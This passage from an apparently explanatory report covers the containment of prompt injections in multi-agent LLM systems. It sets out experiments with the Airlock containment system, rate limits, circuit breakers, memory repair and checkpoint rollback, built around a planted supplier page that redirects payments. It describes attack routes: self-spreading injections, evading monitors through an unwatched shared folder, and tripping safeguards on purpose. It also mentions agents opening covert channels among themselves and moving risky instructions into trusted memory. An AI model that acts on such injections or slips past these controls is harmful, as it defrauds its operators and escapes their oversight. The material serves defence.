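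Until the assistant reads the planner's schedule, it can pick up the error only from there. Blocking the schedule before then prevented all 20 tainted commands and left all 45 answers correct. By the late alert, the assistant also had the error in its memory and no longer needed the schedule. Blocking the schedule at that point stopped none of the 13 remaining tainted commands, the same result as with no response.

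Cutting the planner's edges failed even with the early alert, probably because the planner had already sent the schedule and the rule affects only later messages.

After the early alert, full quarantine and the optimised cut did worse than simple rejection. Each averaged nine correct answers over five runs, because the hold on the schedule arrived before the assistant's first read in only one of them. That run had 45 correct answers and the other four had none. An operator who learns of a planted page would therefore do well to block it before tracing who has read it.

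The cut also depends on the value assigned to tainted answers. When Zhan and colleagues set that value to zero in a simulation, the cut blocked the schedule in all 120 runs before the assistant read it. When they counted tainted answers as useful work, the same simulated service gave 13,556 wrong answers.

### Larger workflows

Zhan and colleagues also tested seven workflows, each with seven agents and between 9 and 34 tasks. Programs with fixed steps played the agents, so every response faced the same messages and fault. A run counted as clean if no tainted work carried out a protected action after the alert. Kept work is the share of at-risk healthy work that finished without being redone, weighted by each task's computing time.

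| Response | Clean runs, of 54 | Median work kept | Median control messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the source | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| Cut the agent's edges | 12 | 100% | 2 |
| Stop the agent's team | 15 | 99% | 1 |
| Stop everything downstream | 54 | 38% | 34 |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% | 7 |
| Full quarantine | 54 | 83% | 12 |
| Optimised cut | 54 | 100% | 26.5 |

Stopping the team worked far less well than in the smart home, because here the bad output often reached other teams. Stopping everything downstream was safe but wasteful, because it also stopped tasks that could have received the bad output but never read it. This is good evidence for recording which tasks read which outputs.

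The evidence for calculating an exact cut is weaker. Over 48 matched runs, the cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 10.6), although its median was 17 points higher. A simpler version of Airlock, which held tainted messages and actions but paused no agents, was also clean in every run and kept a median of 94% of the work. A rule that picked the least disruptive useful switch, one at a time, did about as well as the exact calculation.

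In one extreme test, where tainted agents kept taking extra actions and starting new tasks, the cut kept all the healthy work in each of ten runs, while full quarantine kept 54%. All ten runs used the same workflow, though. Across 1,860 simulated pairs of runs with this kind of active spread, the cut kept 0.76 points less work than full quarantine and was clean 0.91 points more often. Full quarantine seems the better default for most operators, with the cut reserved for systems where pausing an agent would stop something important.

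### The controls that agent software already has

Most companies would start with the controls in the software they already use. Zhan and colleagues ran the same kinds of workflow on A2A, Google's protocol for passing tasks between agents, and on LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In A2A, cancelling the faulty agent left the workflow clean in only 12 of 42 runs, because other agents had already read its output. Cancelling every agent always left the workflow clean but discarded all the work.

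In LangGraph, cancelling the whole run was clean in all 18 runs but kept none of the work. Returning to a checkpoint from before the fault was also clean, and nearly all the work eventually finished, but only 16% of it was kept without being redone. Across the tests, LangGraph reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions.

Stopping a whole run may not stop all of its actions. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls in six agent frameworks, including LangGraph, and found gaps in all of them. In five frameworks, an action on one branch went ahead while a parallel branch was waiting for a person's approval, so it had already happened if the person then refused. Other actions took effect after a run had been cancelled or timed out. Khan's tests used minimal programs built to reveal such gaps, which may explain why Zhan and colleagues saw no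 leaks when they cancelled LangGraph runs.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured the same trade-off in agents' final outputs. They planted a single false claim in teams of agents built with three frameworks, then counted how often the final output was free of the claim and how often it was also usable. AGrail, a defence that checks whole messages, kept the claim out of 79% of outputs, but only 11% of outputs were both free of it and usable. Xie and colleagues' own method splits messages into single claims, checks the doubtful ones and sends bad ones back for correction. At its fastest setting, 89% of outputs were free of the planted claim and 88% were both free of it and usable. The strictest setting raised these figures to 94% and 93% but used almost three times as much text per good result.

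### Language models in a physical building

The workflow tests use fixed programs, which can't judge whether their input is true. Zhan and colleagues therefore also ran a four-room application with language models, including Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents prepared three meeting rooms from a shared calendar, setting lamps and posting announcements, and an assistant answered six questions about the day. The researchers corrupted one booking at the point where either the root planner or a single room's agent read it.

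In every such run, the model that read the false booking accepted it. The false booking resembles the Norvale attack more than a hidden command does, since it contained no suspicious instruction. After the alert, the Qwen agents carried out 60 wrong actions without containment, while none of the models carried out any under either of Airlock's responses. Zhan and colleagues checked the smart-home system's own history and found that none of the 704 lamp commands Airlock had held had reached a lamp.

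When the error entered at the root planner, full quarantine left all six questions unanswered. With the optimised cut, the assistant answered five correctly and got only the question about the corrupted room wrong. The cut therefore preserved real value even though the assistant was tainted, unlike in the smart-home service after a late alert.

### When a cut arrives too late

The 13 preventable lamp commands left several seconds to act. A payment that waits for an overnight batch leaves hours, but an email may be sent in under a second. Airlock's planning delay of 0.4 seconds was longer than the delays the researchers had seen in pilot runs, but in the main runs the slowest 1% of control commands at the busiest site took 2.3 seconds or more. The confirmation step prevents the controller from reporting success too soon, but it can't undo an action that went through in the meantime.

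To test this, the researchers delayed the control commands by one and four seconds. The median time to confirmation rose from 0.12 seconds to 1.15 seconds with the one-second delay and 6.17 seconds with the four-second delay. The deadline-aware cut did not leak at any delay, while a version that ignored deadlines leaked in one of its 12 runs at four seconds. This difference is in the expected direction, but a single leaking run is weak evidence that the deadline calculation matters.

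A slow log did much more damage than slow commands. In a test with 63 agents, the central controller fell behind, and log entries typically reached it 27 to 91 seconds late. None of the 22 runs reached confirmation, and only one was clean. Airlock detected that it couldn't confirm containment and kept its holds in place. Zhan and colleagues put the limit of their prototype at roughly ten agents on three computers, which would be enough for the purchasing system but not for a large company. Their simulator predicted that every run with 32 sites would be clean, but none of the ten testbed runs was. The simulator treats logs as arriving instantly, so its other results also deserve some caution.

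Recording everything also takes time. Passing a very small task to another agent took 165 to 836 milliseconds with Airlock and 7 to 50 with A2A. Whole workflows with Airlock still finished within 8.5% of A2A's time, because the agents spent most of it working. *EdgeCitadel* (Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi, 2026) reports a median of 2.78 milliseconds for a message and its reply in an earlier version, on a single computer. The recorder in that version only monitored the traffic, so it could crash without disturbing the agents, but it couldn't hold back a message.

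### How far to trust the comparison

Zhan and colleagues built all the responses they compared with Airlock themselves, and some are much simpler than the published methods they represent. They credit "reject the source" to Xie and colleagues, whose method also screens individual claims and undoes work based on bad ones. When Xie and colleagues removed their quarantine and rollback step, the share of outputs free of the false claim fell to 3%, about the same as with no defence. "Stop the agent's team" represents Zhou and colleagues' GUARDIAN, which removes only the agent it flags. G-Safeguard normally checks every agent again after each round and might have flagged the assistant later, but the alert in these tests named only the planner. The tables therefore show how Airlock compares with simple rules that an operator in a hurry may well use, but not how it ranks against the published defences.

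Nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the experiments. The researchers did record their predictions in an internal log before each set of runs, and they report the ones that failed. For example, they expected the optimised cut to contain more runs than the simpler version that pauses no agents, but the two tied. The workflow tests had no failures in 54 runs, which would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5% if the runs were independent. They may not have been independent, because they were three repetitions each of 18 set-ups.

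Operators rarely know the true source at the start, although the main tests assume they do. In a separate test of 36 runs, the alert named only the first bad result downstream. Backward tracing ranked that result first and the true source second in every run. With a single alert, though, the method can only rank candidates by their distance from the reported result, so a source several steps further back would rank lower.

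When Airlock contained only the first candidate on the list, three of the four workflows stayed clean in all 27 runs. The fourth leaked in all nine of its runs because the source had also fed other branches. In the Norvale case, the equivalent mistake would be to start from the bad payment draft and miss a second agent that had read the same summary. Zhan and colleagues suggest treating all the candidates as sources, which would be safer but stop more healthy work.

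### Reading a text and being influenced by it

Airlock marks cautiously, so it can mark a lot of work as tainted. In a trial with three coding assistants, an outdated file led to three faulty entries on a shared message board, and Airlock marked 11 of the board's 22 entries as tainted. An agent that read a tainted entry to correct it also became tainted.

Comparing the content itself would mark less, but it is easier to fool. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that checks where the material in an action came from, had trouble with parameters that a model had rewritten and with text that an agent had good reason to reuse. A research agent does this kind of rewriting as part of its job when it paraphrases a planted page. For a system that makes payments, the wider marking seems worthwhile, as long as staff can clear harmless work quickly.

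### Actions that bypass the software

The proof, the experiments and Khan's proposed repair for the stop controls all assume that every protected action passes through Airlock's daemons. In a real company, much of the work leaves the system. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a single task can leave behind scheduled jobs, queue entries and delegated credentials with other providers, and these can keep working after the local process has stopped. If the bank has already accepted a payment order for account 7731, the manufacturer's daemon can't hold it, so somebody has to call the bank.

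Companies can already install the underlying software, the public EdgeCitadel package. It connects agents such as Claude Code and Codex and gives them tools for passing on tasks and viewing traces, but its documentation page doesn't mention Airlock or containment. The package leaves an agent's other tools in place, so a coding agent with its own command line could still reach the network directly unless the company blocks that route separately.

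Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents don't try to evade the controls. Their tests cover false data and agents that overstep their permissions, but not an attacker who knows how Airlock works. Such an attacker could inject an instruction telling the research agent to leave the account number in a shared folder that no daemon watches. The record would show no link between that agent and the next one to open the folder. Agents may also find such channels without an attacker's help. Before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a shared package repository to post messages to each other.

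## Rate limits and automatic cut-offs

A rate limit always caps how often a component can do something, so it slows even an injection that nobody has noticed. Airlock, by contrast, acts only after an alert, and it works best when the alert identifies the true source. An automatic cut-off stops a component when its activity crosses a threshold.

### What an operator can limit

| Limit | Example from the purchasing system | What it slows |
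|---|---|---|
| Calls to a tool | 20 calls an hour to the mail tool | An injection that sends mail to many suppliers |
| Messages between agents | 5 summaries an hour from the research agent | An injection that agents pass to each other |
| New recipients | 2 new email addresses an hour | Copies or data sent to strangers |
| Writes to shared memory | 3 saved memories per task | A series of false memories |
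| Documents admitted to a collection | 50 pages a day from one website | A flood of planted pages |
| Spending | A daily total for payments to new accounts | Repeated false payments |
| Data sent out | 1 megabyte a day | Bulk theft |

A limit on one resource can't replace a limit on another. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which LLM agents overran their budgets, includes a test of two models under the same cap on steps. GPT-4o-mini ran eight steps before the cap stopped it. Claude Haiku 4.5 finished in three steps but cost more than seven times as much. An operator who wants to limit spending therefore has to measure it directly. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, proposes separate budgets for tool calls, text, time and the risk of a harmful change.

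A program outside the model has to enforce the limits, because a model that obeys an injection may well ignore an instruction to send fewer messages.

### Token buckets

Software commonly enforces a rate limit with a token bucket, where a token is a permit to do something once. Suppose the research agent's bucket holds 10 permits and gains 5 an hour:

1. The bucket starts full.
2. Each message uses one permit.
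3. The program adds a permit every 12 minutes, unless the bucket already holds 10.
4. When the bucket is empty, the next message waits for a permit.

Over t hours, the agent can send at most 10 + 5t messages. A hijacked agent with a full bucket could send 15 messages in the first hour, three times the nominal rate. A smaller bucket reduces that burst but delays more of the agent's legitimate work.

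### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic cut-off that can reconnect a component later:

1. While the breaker is closed, calls pass through and the program counts errors, spending or some other sign of trouble.
2. When the count crosses a threshold, the breaker opens and blocks further calls.
3. After a set time, the breaker lets a few test calls through.
4. If they succeed, it closes again. If they fail, it stays open.

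The test calls can detect a broken server because it fails visibly, but a poisoned tool can answer them perfectly. After a suspected injection, a person should therefore decide when to reconnect the tool.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes breakers against attacks that run up an agent's bill. One ends a session once its cost exceeds $0.05 in the strictest setting or $0.50 in the loosest. Another, in its strict setting, trips if the model's input grows in one turn by more than 5,000 tokens (pieces of text), or by more than both 2,000 tokens and twice the length of the first input. Growth of 2,500 tokens would stop a session that began with 1,000 tokens, but not one that began with 4,000. This breaker could trip on a long injection in a tool's reply or on a long but harmless contract.

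The cost breaker stops later calls but not the call that crosses the threshold. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, handles this by reserving the maximum cost before each model call and charging the actual cost afterwards. This works only if the maximum is realistic, and one estimator in *Token Budgets* reserved too little when the prompt included tools. A payment that fits within the budget still needs separate approval.

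### The throttle for computer worms

Security researchers developed a similar limit against computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson observed that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as possible. An uninfected machine makes fewer connections, many of them to machines it has contacted recently. He therefore proposed limiting only connections to new machines.

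Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built the throttle as follows:

1. The program keeps a list of up to five recent destinations, and connections to those pass at once.
2. A connection to a new destination passes if the list has a free place. Otherwise it joins a queue.
3. Once a second, the program releases the destination at the front of the queue.
4. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the program blocks all further connections.

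The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm, in a quarter of a second, after it had made one connection. A test worm that tried only 20 connections a second ran for 5.4 seconds and made five connections. A worm that tried fewer than one new connection a second would never fill the queue.

The throttle also had to be on most machines to slow the spread much. Without throttles, the Nimda worm infected all 16 machines on a network in about 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of them made little difference. With three-quarters throttled, the worm reached only about half of the machines in the same time, and with all of them throttled it couldn't spread. An operator should therefore limit every agent, including those that seem unimportant.

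Williamson later designed a limit for email viruses, which send messages to different addresses at a much higher rate than people do. A cap on an agent's new recipients works the same way, but an injection can also spread between agents that are already in contact. The research agent writes to the purchasing assistant every day, so the cap wouldn't delay the summary that names account 7731.

### A simple model of spread

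Suppose each infected agent sends c messages an hour, and each message infects its reader with probability p. An infected agent then infects an average of cp others an hour, and those agents start doing the same. If one agent is infected at the start, the expected number after T hours is about

e^(cpT)

With p = 0.05 and T = 4, the result depends heavily on c.

| Messages per hour (c) | cpT | Expected number of infected agents |
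|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 × 0.05 × 4 = 4 | e⁴ ≈ 55 |
| 5 | 5 × 0.05 × 4 = 1 | e¹ ≈ 3 |

Like a waiting period for tool updates, the lower limit only delays an attack. At five messages an hour, the injection would still reach 55 agents, but it would take 16 hours instead of four.

To end the outbreak, operators have to clean infected agents faster than those agents infect others. At p = 0.05, an agent infects one other for every 20 messages it sends, on average. If agents send 20 messages an hour, operators have to clean each infected agent within an hour on average to keep up. At five messages an hour, they have four hours. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that epidemic models of ordinary computer viruses have a similar threshold, set by contact and cure rates.

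The formula rests on several assumptions that often fail:

- **Every message reaches an uninfected agent.** A company with 30 agents can't have 55 infected ones, and growth slows as fewer uninfected agents remain.
- **Newly infected agents start sending at once.** If they send only in hourly batches, the number multiplies by 1 + cp each hour. Four hours at 20 messages an hour then gives 2⁴ = 16 infected agents instead of 55.
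- **The infection probability stays the same.** It can fall as agents reword the injection, or rise if several agents repeat the same claim.
- **All agents are alike.** *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an invented example with two groups. An infected agent infects an average of 0.75 others within the first group or 0.45 within the second, so neither group could sustain an outbreak alone. Once the example includes infections between the groups, each generation is about 9% larger than the last. Halving only the infections between groups would make the outbreak shrink, so the links between teams may need the tightest limits.

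### Direct evidence from LLM agents

Nobody appears to have varied a rate limit in a system of LLM agents and measured how far an injection spread. Experiments show that injections can spread from agent to agent, and a few give indirect evidence of how less contact between agents affects that spread.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a self-spreading injection on OpenClaw agents with five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. They then modelled its spread among 40,000 agents. When each agent had five contacts per cycle, 37% to 58% of agents stayed infected even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle. At the average success rate, the infection died out only when operators cleaned at that rate and each agent had one contact per cycle. The projection supports combining limits on contacts with cleaning,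 but it assumes that all agents have the same number of contacts, and nobody has tested it on a real network.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) varied how many neighbours each agent had in small networks running Grok 4.3. With two, four and five neighbours, an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 agents respectively adopted what the first agent passed on, which is a third of the exposed agents each time, as the simple model would predict. In the 12 tasks followed to the end, 20% of the other agents adopted it at some point with two neighbours, and 33% with either four or five. A small reduction in contacts may therefore have little effect on how many agents eventually adopt it. The experiment limited which agents could talk to each other rather than how often they talked.

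Evidence from file sharing gives less support for limiting messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), simulated personal assistants had no direct contact and could pick up the injection only from files their users exchanged. The study varied the workload from an average of 1.2 to 4.6 files received per assistant and found no clear trend in how far the injection spread. The busiest simulations were also the largest and longest, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of workload.

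In larger simulations with 30 assistants, the injection reached 60% to 100% of them, depending on the model and the set-up. The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, rather than exponentially as the formula would have predicted, because assistants came across infected files only occasionally.

The most active 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the run's 30 infections. Once the file was in circulation, a limit on its author's messages would not have slowed its spread. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends capping how many agents one message can reach. An operator could similarly hold any new file after its first few readers until somebody has checked it.

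A limit on new recipients would also have missed most of this attack, because every infected assistant sent its files to the same outside server, which would have counted as new only once per assistant. The server inserted a fresh copy of the injection into the files and returned them. A list of approved outside servers would have blocked it from the start.

An operator can also try to lower p. This has the same effect in the formula as lowering c, but it doesn't delay honest messages. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to self-spreading ideas. In the AgentWorm tests, however, the strongest warning only reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. The injection there had entered the agent's own configuration, where the model often gave it as much authority as the warning. A warning is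 worth adding, but an operator shouldn't relax the limits because of it.

### Harm that stays within the limits

*Mind the Web* (2025) points out that a rate limit may not prevent a single high-impact action. The thief in the Norvale case needs only one payment, and a spending cap would stop that payment only if the invoice exceeded the cap. The loss may also be permanent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) stresses that a finalised blockchain payment can't be reversed. Requiring a telephone call before the first payment to a changed account would protect the manufacturer better than any hourly limit.

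Slow leaks can also stay within a limit. A summary of thirty unpaid invoices, at 200 characters each, is about 6 kilobytes. A daily cap of 1 megabyte would let the assistant send it more than 160 times a day. A daily cap of 1 kilobyte would make the theft take six days but would also block most ordinary email.

Rate limits also do little against a poisoned document that people have good reason to use. The crawler adds the planted page only once, so it counts once toward the daily limit. The assistant may then read it for every question about Norvale, and each read is legitimate. A cap on reads would also block Norvale's genuine product page, which staff need just as often.

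### Delayed work and deliberate trips

Legitimate work also comes in bursts. If the assistant has 60 drafts to send at the end of a quarter, and its bucket holds 10 permits and gains 5 an hour, the last draft would wait ten hours. *Mind the Web* warns that strict limits can disrupt exploratory or multi-step tasks, and suggests estimating from the user's original request how many actions a task should need. Twycross and Williamson received no complaints when they tried their throttle on colleagues' machines. But that was in 2003, with people using the machines, and agents may contact new destinations far more often.

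An attacker can use a cut-off to disable a healthy component. Suppose a cut-off disconnects the bank-detail checker after 100 calls in an hour. The thief sends the manufacturer enough fake supplier enquiries to reach that limit, and the assistant triggers the cut-off by checking each one. If the system pays without a check whenever the checker is unavailable, the false Norvale invoice goes through. If it stops all payments instead, the thief has shut down purchasing.

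Related attacks target guardrails, which are programs that check what goes into or out of a model. *From Shield to Target* (2026) tests attacks that overload a guardrail shared by several agents, using text planted in tool outputs, agent messages, shared memory or user instructions. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes an attack in which a short, meaningless string in a prompt template (22 characters in one example) makes a safeguard reject harmless requests. Neither paper tests a rate limit, but both attacks use a protective control to disrupt the service it protects.

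Repeated false alarms can also wear down the staff. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* (2004) describes an attacker who keeps setting off alarms until administrators ignore or disable them, and then begins the real attack.

### Graded limits and separate budgets

An attacker who deliberately triggers a cut-off gains less if the response is graded. Above 50 checks an hour, the manufacturer's system could slow the bank-detail checker, and above 100 it could ask a person whether to disconnect it. The worm throttle likewise delayed suspicious connections before blocking them, so a brief false alarm caused the user only a short wait. Graded responses suit reversible actions, but a payment to a changed account should wait for approval from the start.

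The operator also has to decide what happens while the checker is disconnected. The manufacturer could keep paying accounts it has used before and hold payments to new or changed ones. The thief could then delay payments to new suppliers by disabling the checker, but couldn't get the false invoice paid that way.

Giving each outside sender a separate allowance limits the disruption from a flood of fake enquiries, because the flood uses up only that sender's share. An attacker with many email addresses can get around this, so unknown senders also need a combined limit. *Agent libOS* counts each use against the agent responsible and every process above it, so an agent can't escape its limit by creating helpers. But one flooded helper could use up the whole group's allowance unless it has its own smaller cap.

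Human review works only if reviewers can keep up with the alarms. The system could group alarms with the same cause into one case, so that a hundred fake enquiries produce one request for approval. The reviewer would still need to see the individual calls, because a real attack might be among them.

The right thresholds vary by system. Twycross and Williamson ran recorded network traffic through a simulated throttle to see what it would delay. The manufacturer could do the same with its assistant's logs, as long as the logs include the end of a quarter, when the most drafts would be waiting.

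## Studies of repair, rollback and readmission

Quarantine and rate limits restrict what an injection can do next, but they don't remove the saved memories and waiting drafts that already contain account 7731. Suppose the operator isolates the planted page three weeks after the crawler copied it. By then the memory software has also merged the account number into a summary about Norvale, a cached search result contains the page's text, and a clerk has received the number by email.

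Correcting an agent in conversation may not help for long if the poisoned memory stays in storage. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes a test for this, in which a user corrects the agent and the attack counts as successful if the agent later returns to the malicious tool. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) notes that clearing the conversation doesn't undo anything the agent has written to its environment.

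In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how much derived material survives when its source becomes invalid. In six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, 70% to 94% of the affected items stayed in service, and at least 92% of later actions still relied on invalid information. The sources became invalid through deletions, corrections and software changes rather than attacks, but a poisoned source would probably leave derived items behind in the same way.

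### The order of recovery

1. Copy the memory, caches, drafts and logs before changing anything.
2. List the descendants, meaning everything derived from the planted page, by following the provenance record forwards.
3. Withdraw all the descendants, then delete, correct or rebuild each one.
4. Replay the work that depended on them, with the mail tool and payment agent disconnected.
5. Compensate for actions that nobody can undo, for example by mailing a correction.
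6. Test the repaired system before the isolated component returns.

Operators should copy an agent's memory before cleaning it or asking the agent to clean it, partly because the agent may change the evidence. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes agents that edited their own memory files in response to an attack. Some edits removed the injection or added security rules, but others moved risky instructions to a more trusted location.

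The list of descendants can only include what the provenance record captures. If the clerk typed account 7731 into a spreadsheet, no log connects the spreadsheet to the page, so someone has to ask the clerk about such copies.

How to repair a descendant depends on what it is. *MemTX* (2026), a design for agent memory, treats four kinds differently.

| Descendant | Treatment in MemTX | Example from the purchasing system |
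|---|---|---|
| Stored belief | Revoke it | "Norvale uses account 7731" |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantine it and rebuild it from the surviving sources | The summary about Norvale |
| Reversible action | Compensate for it | A scheduled payment that the operator can cancel |
| Irreversible action | Record it as a leaked effect | The email that the clerk has read |

MemTX labels each tool's actions as reversible or irreversible in advance, but a reversible payment can become irreversible. The manufacturer may be able to cancel it in the afternoon but not after the bank has settled it overnight.

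### Rebuilding what has read the poison

MemoRepair, a system by Zhao and colleagues, withdraws every descendant before repairing any. It then returns a rebuilt item to service only if the item passes a check and everything it was rebuilt from has also been repaired. This prevents the system from rebuilding the Norvale summary from a memory that still contains account 7731.

No invalid item stayed in service in the MemoRepair tests, which follows from the design if the provenance record is complete. The amount the system could rebuild is therefore the more useful result. When a source was deleted, MemoRepair restored 22% of the items that qualified for rebuilding in one dataset and 5% in the other. When the researchers supplied a corrected source, it restored 45% and 33%. An operator who gets the right account number from Norvale by telephone may therefore save much more of the assistant's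 memory than one who only deletes the page.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, studied repair after an agent had acted on a bad memory. Their method follows recorded links from that memory to later claims, plans, tool calls and memories. It keeps anything an unaffected source also supports, and replays only the steps that matter for the final answer. They compared it with other responses in 150 staged cases from shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o. They counted a recurrence when the repaired system answered correctly but then failed when given the same request again. The third column below combines their recovery and recurrence figures.

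| Response | Correct answer after repair | Correct again when asked later | Harmless memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34% | 19% | 79% | 4.1 |
| Erase the whole memory | 41% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Targeted repair (their method) | 85% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Targeted repair, but with nearly every step replayed | 84% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

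The targeted method did best on the first answer but did worse than the language model's repair plan when the request was repeated. Replaying nearly everything gave the most lasting repair but took about four times as many model calls. For a system that makes payments, the extra calls seem well worth it. But each result comes from a single run per case, and the researchers told every method which memories were faulty.

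The rule for keeping supported items could also leave poison in place, because it keeps any item with one unaffected source, even if that source supports only part of the item. A Norvale draft based on the genuine price list and the planted page would be kept, although its account number came from the planted page. In the experiment, the rule kept 141 of the 143 derived memories it examined, and the method quarantined none of them. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the method removes poisoned descendants from memory.

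### Compensating without repeating an action

Replays and ordinary retries can both repeat a payment. If a payment goes through but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may assume it failed and pay again. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this fault in 12 tasks, including wire transfers and subscription renewals, running each task once normally and once with the fault. Agents that simply retried duplicated an outside action in 53% of trials.

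A common remedy is an idempotency key, a fixed identifier that lets the receiving server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. In the three tasks whose servers supported such keys, the agents always recovered and never duplicated an action. But across all 12 tasks, the keys lowered the duplication rate only to 45%, because the servers in the other nine tasks ignored them. The main tests used two small Llama models, but some agents running commercial models also failed to recover from the fault in tasks they could otherwise do.

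The key can also fail if the software derives it from the request and the agent words its second request differently. The manufacturer could derive the key from the invoice number instead. Before replaying any Norvale payment, the operator should check the bank's record, since the assistant's log may be missing a payment that went through.

### Rollback that brings the poison back

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of part of their state, and can roll back to one after a failure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Safe to Resume?* that rolling back after an injection can leave the system unsafe even when the rollback works as designed, because it restores only some parts of the system.

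In the first case, a user asks Hermes, a general-purpose agent, to remove malicious code from a software project and prepare the project for release. The attacker has supplied a skill, a file of instructions that the agent follows for jobs like this.

1. Hermes saves a checkpoint of the project files just before it edits them, so the checkpoint contains the malicious code.
2. The agent removes the code and runs a trusted security check, which the cleaned files pass.
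3. The skill sends the agent to a release file that doesn't exist, and the job fails.
4. Following the skill's advice on recovery, the user restores the checkpoint. The malicious code returns, but the agent still has the passing result.
5. The agent releases the malicious files as checked.

Both the check and the checkpoint were genuine. The manufacturer could make the same mistake without an attacker's help if it restored the supplier collection from a backup containing the planted page and the assistant's notes still listed the collection as checked. To prevent this, the operator can store each check's result with a hash of the files it covered, and repeat the check whenever the hash doesn't match the current files.

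In the second case, Cline, a coding assistant, uses a test mailbox and a real one. A rollback returns Cline to the point where it was about to forward mail from the test mailbox. The mail service doesn't roll back and still has the real mailbox selected, so Cline forwards real mail. In the third case, a LangGraph workflow pays an approved invoice and then requests a receipt from a service that the attacker controls. The service returns an error before LangGraph has recorded the payment. After recovery, the workflow pays the invoice again under the same approval.

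To see how often rollback creates such conditions, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two public benchmarks on five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs with the model DeepSeek-V4. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, repeated the later steps where necessary, and looked for five kinds of failure:

- **Missing state:** the checkpoint left out something inside the system that later steps needed.
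- **Mismatched state:** the restored parts came from different moments.
- **Outside change:** something outside the system had changed since the checkpoint.
- **Different replay:** the repeated steps led to a different result that mattered for the task.
- **Forgotten action:** an outside action remained in effect, but the restored agent had no record of it.

The table shows how many of each system's 347 runs had each failure. One run could have several.

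| System | What a checkpoint saves | Missing state | Mismatched state | Outside change | Different replay | Forgotten action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Workflow state | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | Workflow state | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | Project files | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | Project files, linked to the task history | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
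| E2B | A whole sandbox, including running programs | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All 1,735 runs | | 1,166 (67%) | 489 (28%) | 198 (11%) | 1,174 (68%) | 40 (2%) |

E2B had no missing or mismatched state because it saves files and running programs together, which is a good reason to prefer whole-sandbox snapshots. Forgotten actions were rare mainly because few of the benchmark tasks used outside services, so the 2% rate is a poor estimate for a system that sends payments.

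These counts measure hazards, so a replay that took a different route counted as a failure if it could affect the task's outcome, whether or not it would help an attacker. But when the researchers built attacks from 30 of the failures, assuming a malicious skill, all 30 worked.

Changing when the agent records an action doesn't solve the problem. In 96 further workflows involving payments, messages and other outside changes, Wu and colleagues interrupted the agent between the action and its record. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first. The agent either repeated an action it had taken or skipped one it hadn't. Every interruption came at the worst moment, so these rates don't show how often such failures happen by chance. The results do support checking with the outside service before resuming.

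### Faults that a checkpoint replays

Restoring a checkpoint also does little good if the agent resumes with faulty instructions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated the error. The agents or their software attempted some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but never fully removed the bad state. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

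These were ordinary errors rather than injections, a language model labelled them, and nobody reran the tasks to test its judgements. But the same pattern could occur in the purchasing system. If account 7731 was already part of the assistant's standing plan for Norvale invoices when yesterday's checkpoint was saved, restoring the checkpoint would also restore that plan.

The paper also collects checkpoint failures and proposed remedies from other work. After a restore, an agent may repeat a request in slightly different words, so that the server treats it as new, or may get back a permission it has already used. A system called ACRFence logs irreversible actions so that a restored agent can't blindly repeat them. Cordon queues outgoing actions until it has checked the whole task. Planarian records a compensating action for each remote change and runs it during a rollback. Wang, Wen and colleagues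 conclude that none of the systems they list removes the need to reconcile actions that outside services have already accepted.

### Measuring a recovery

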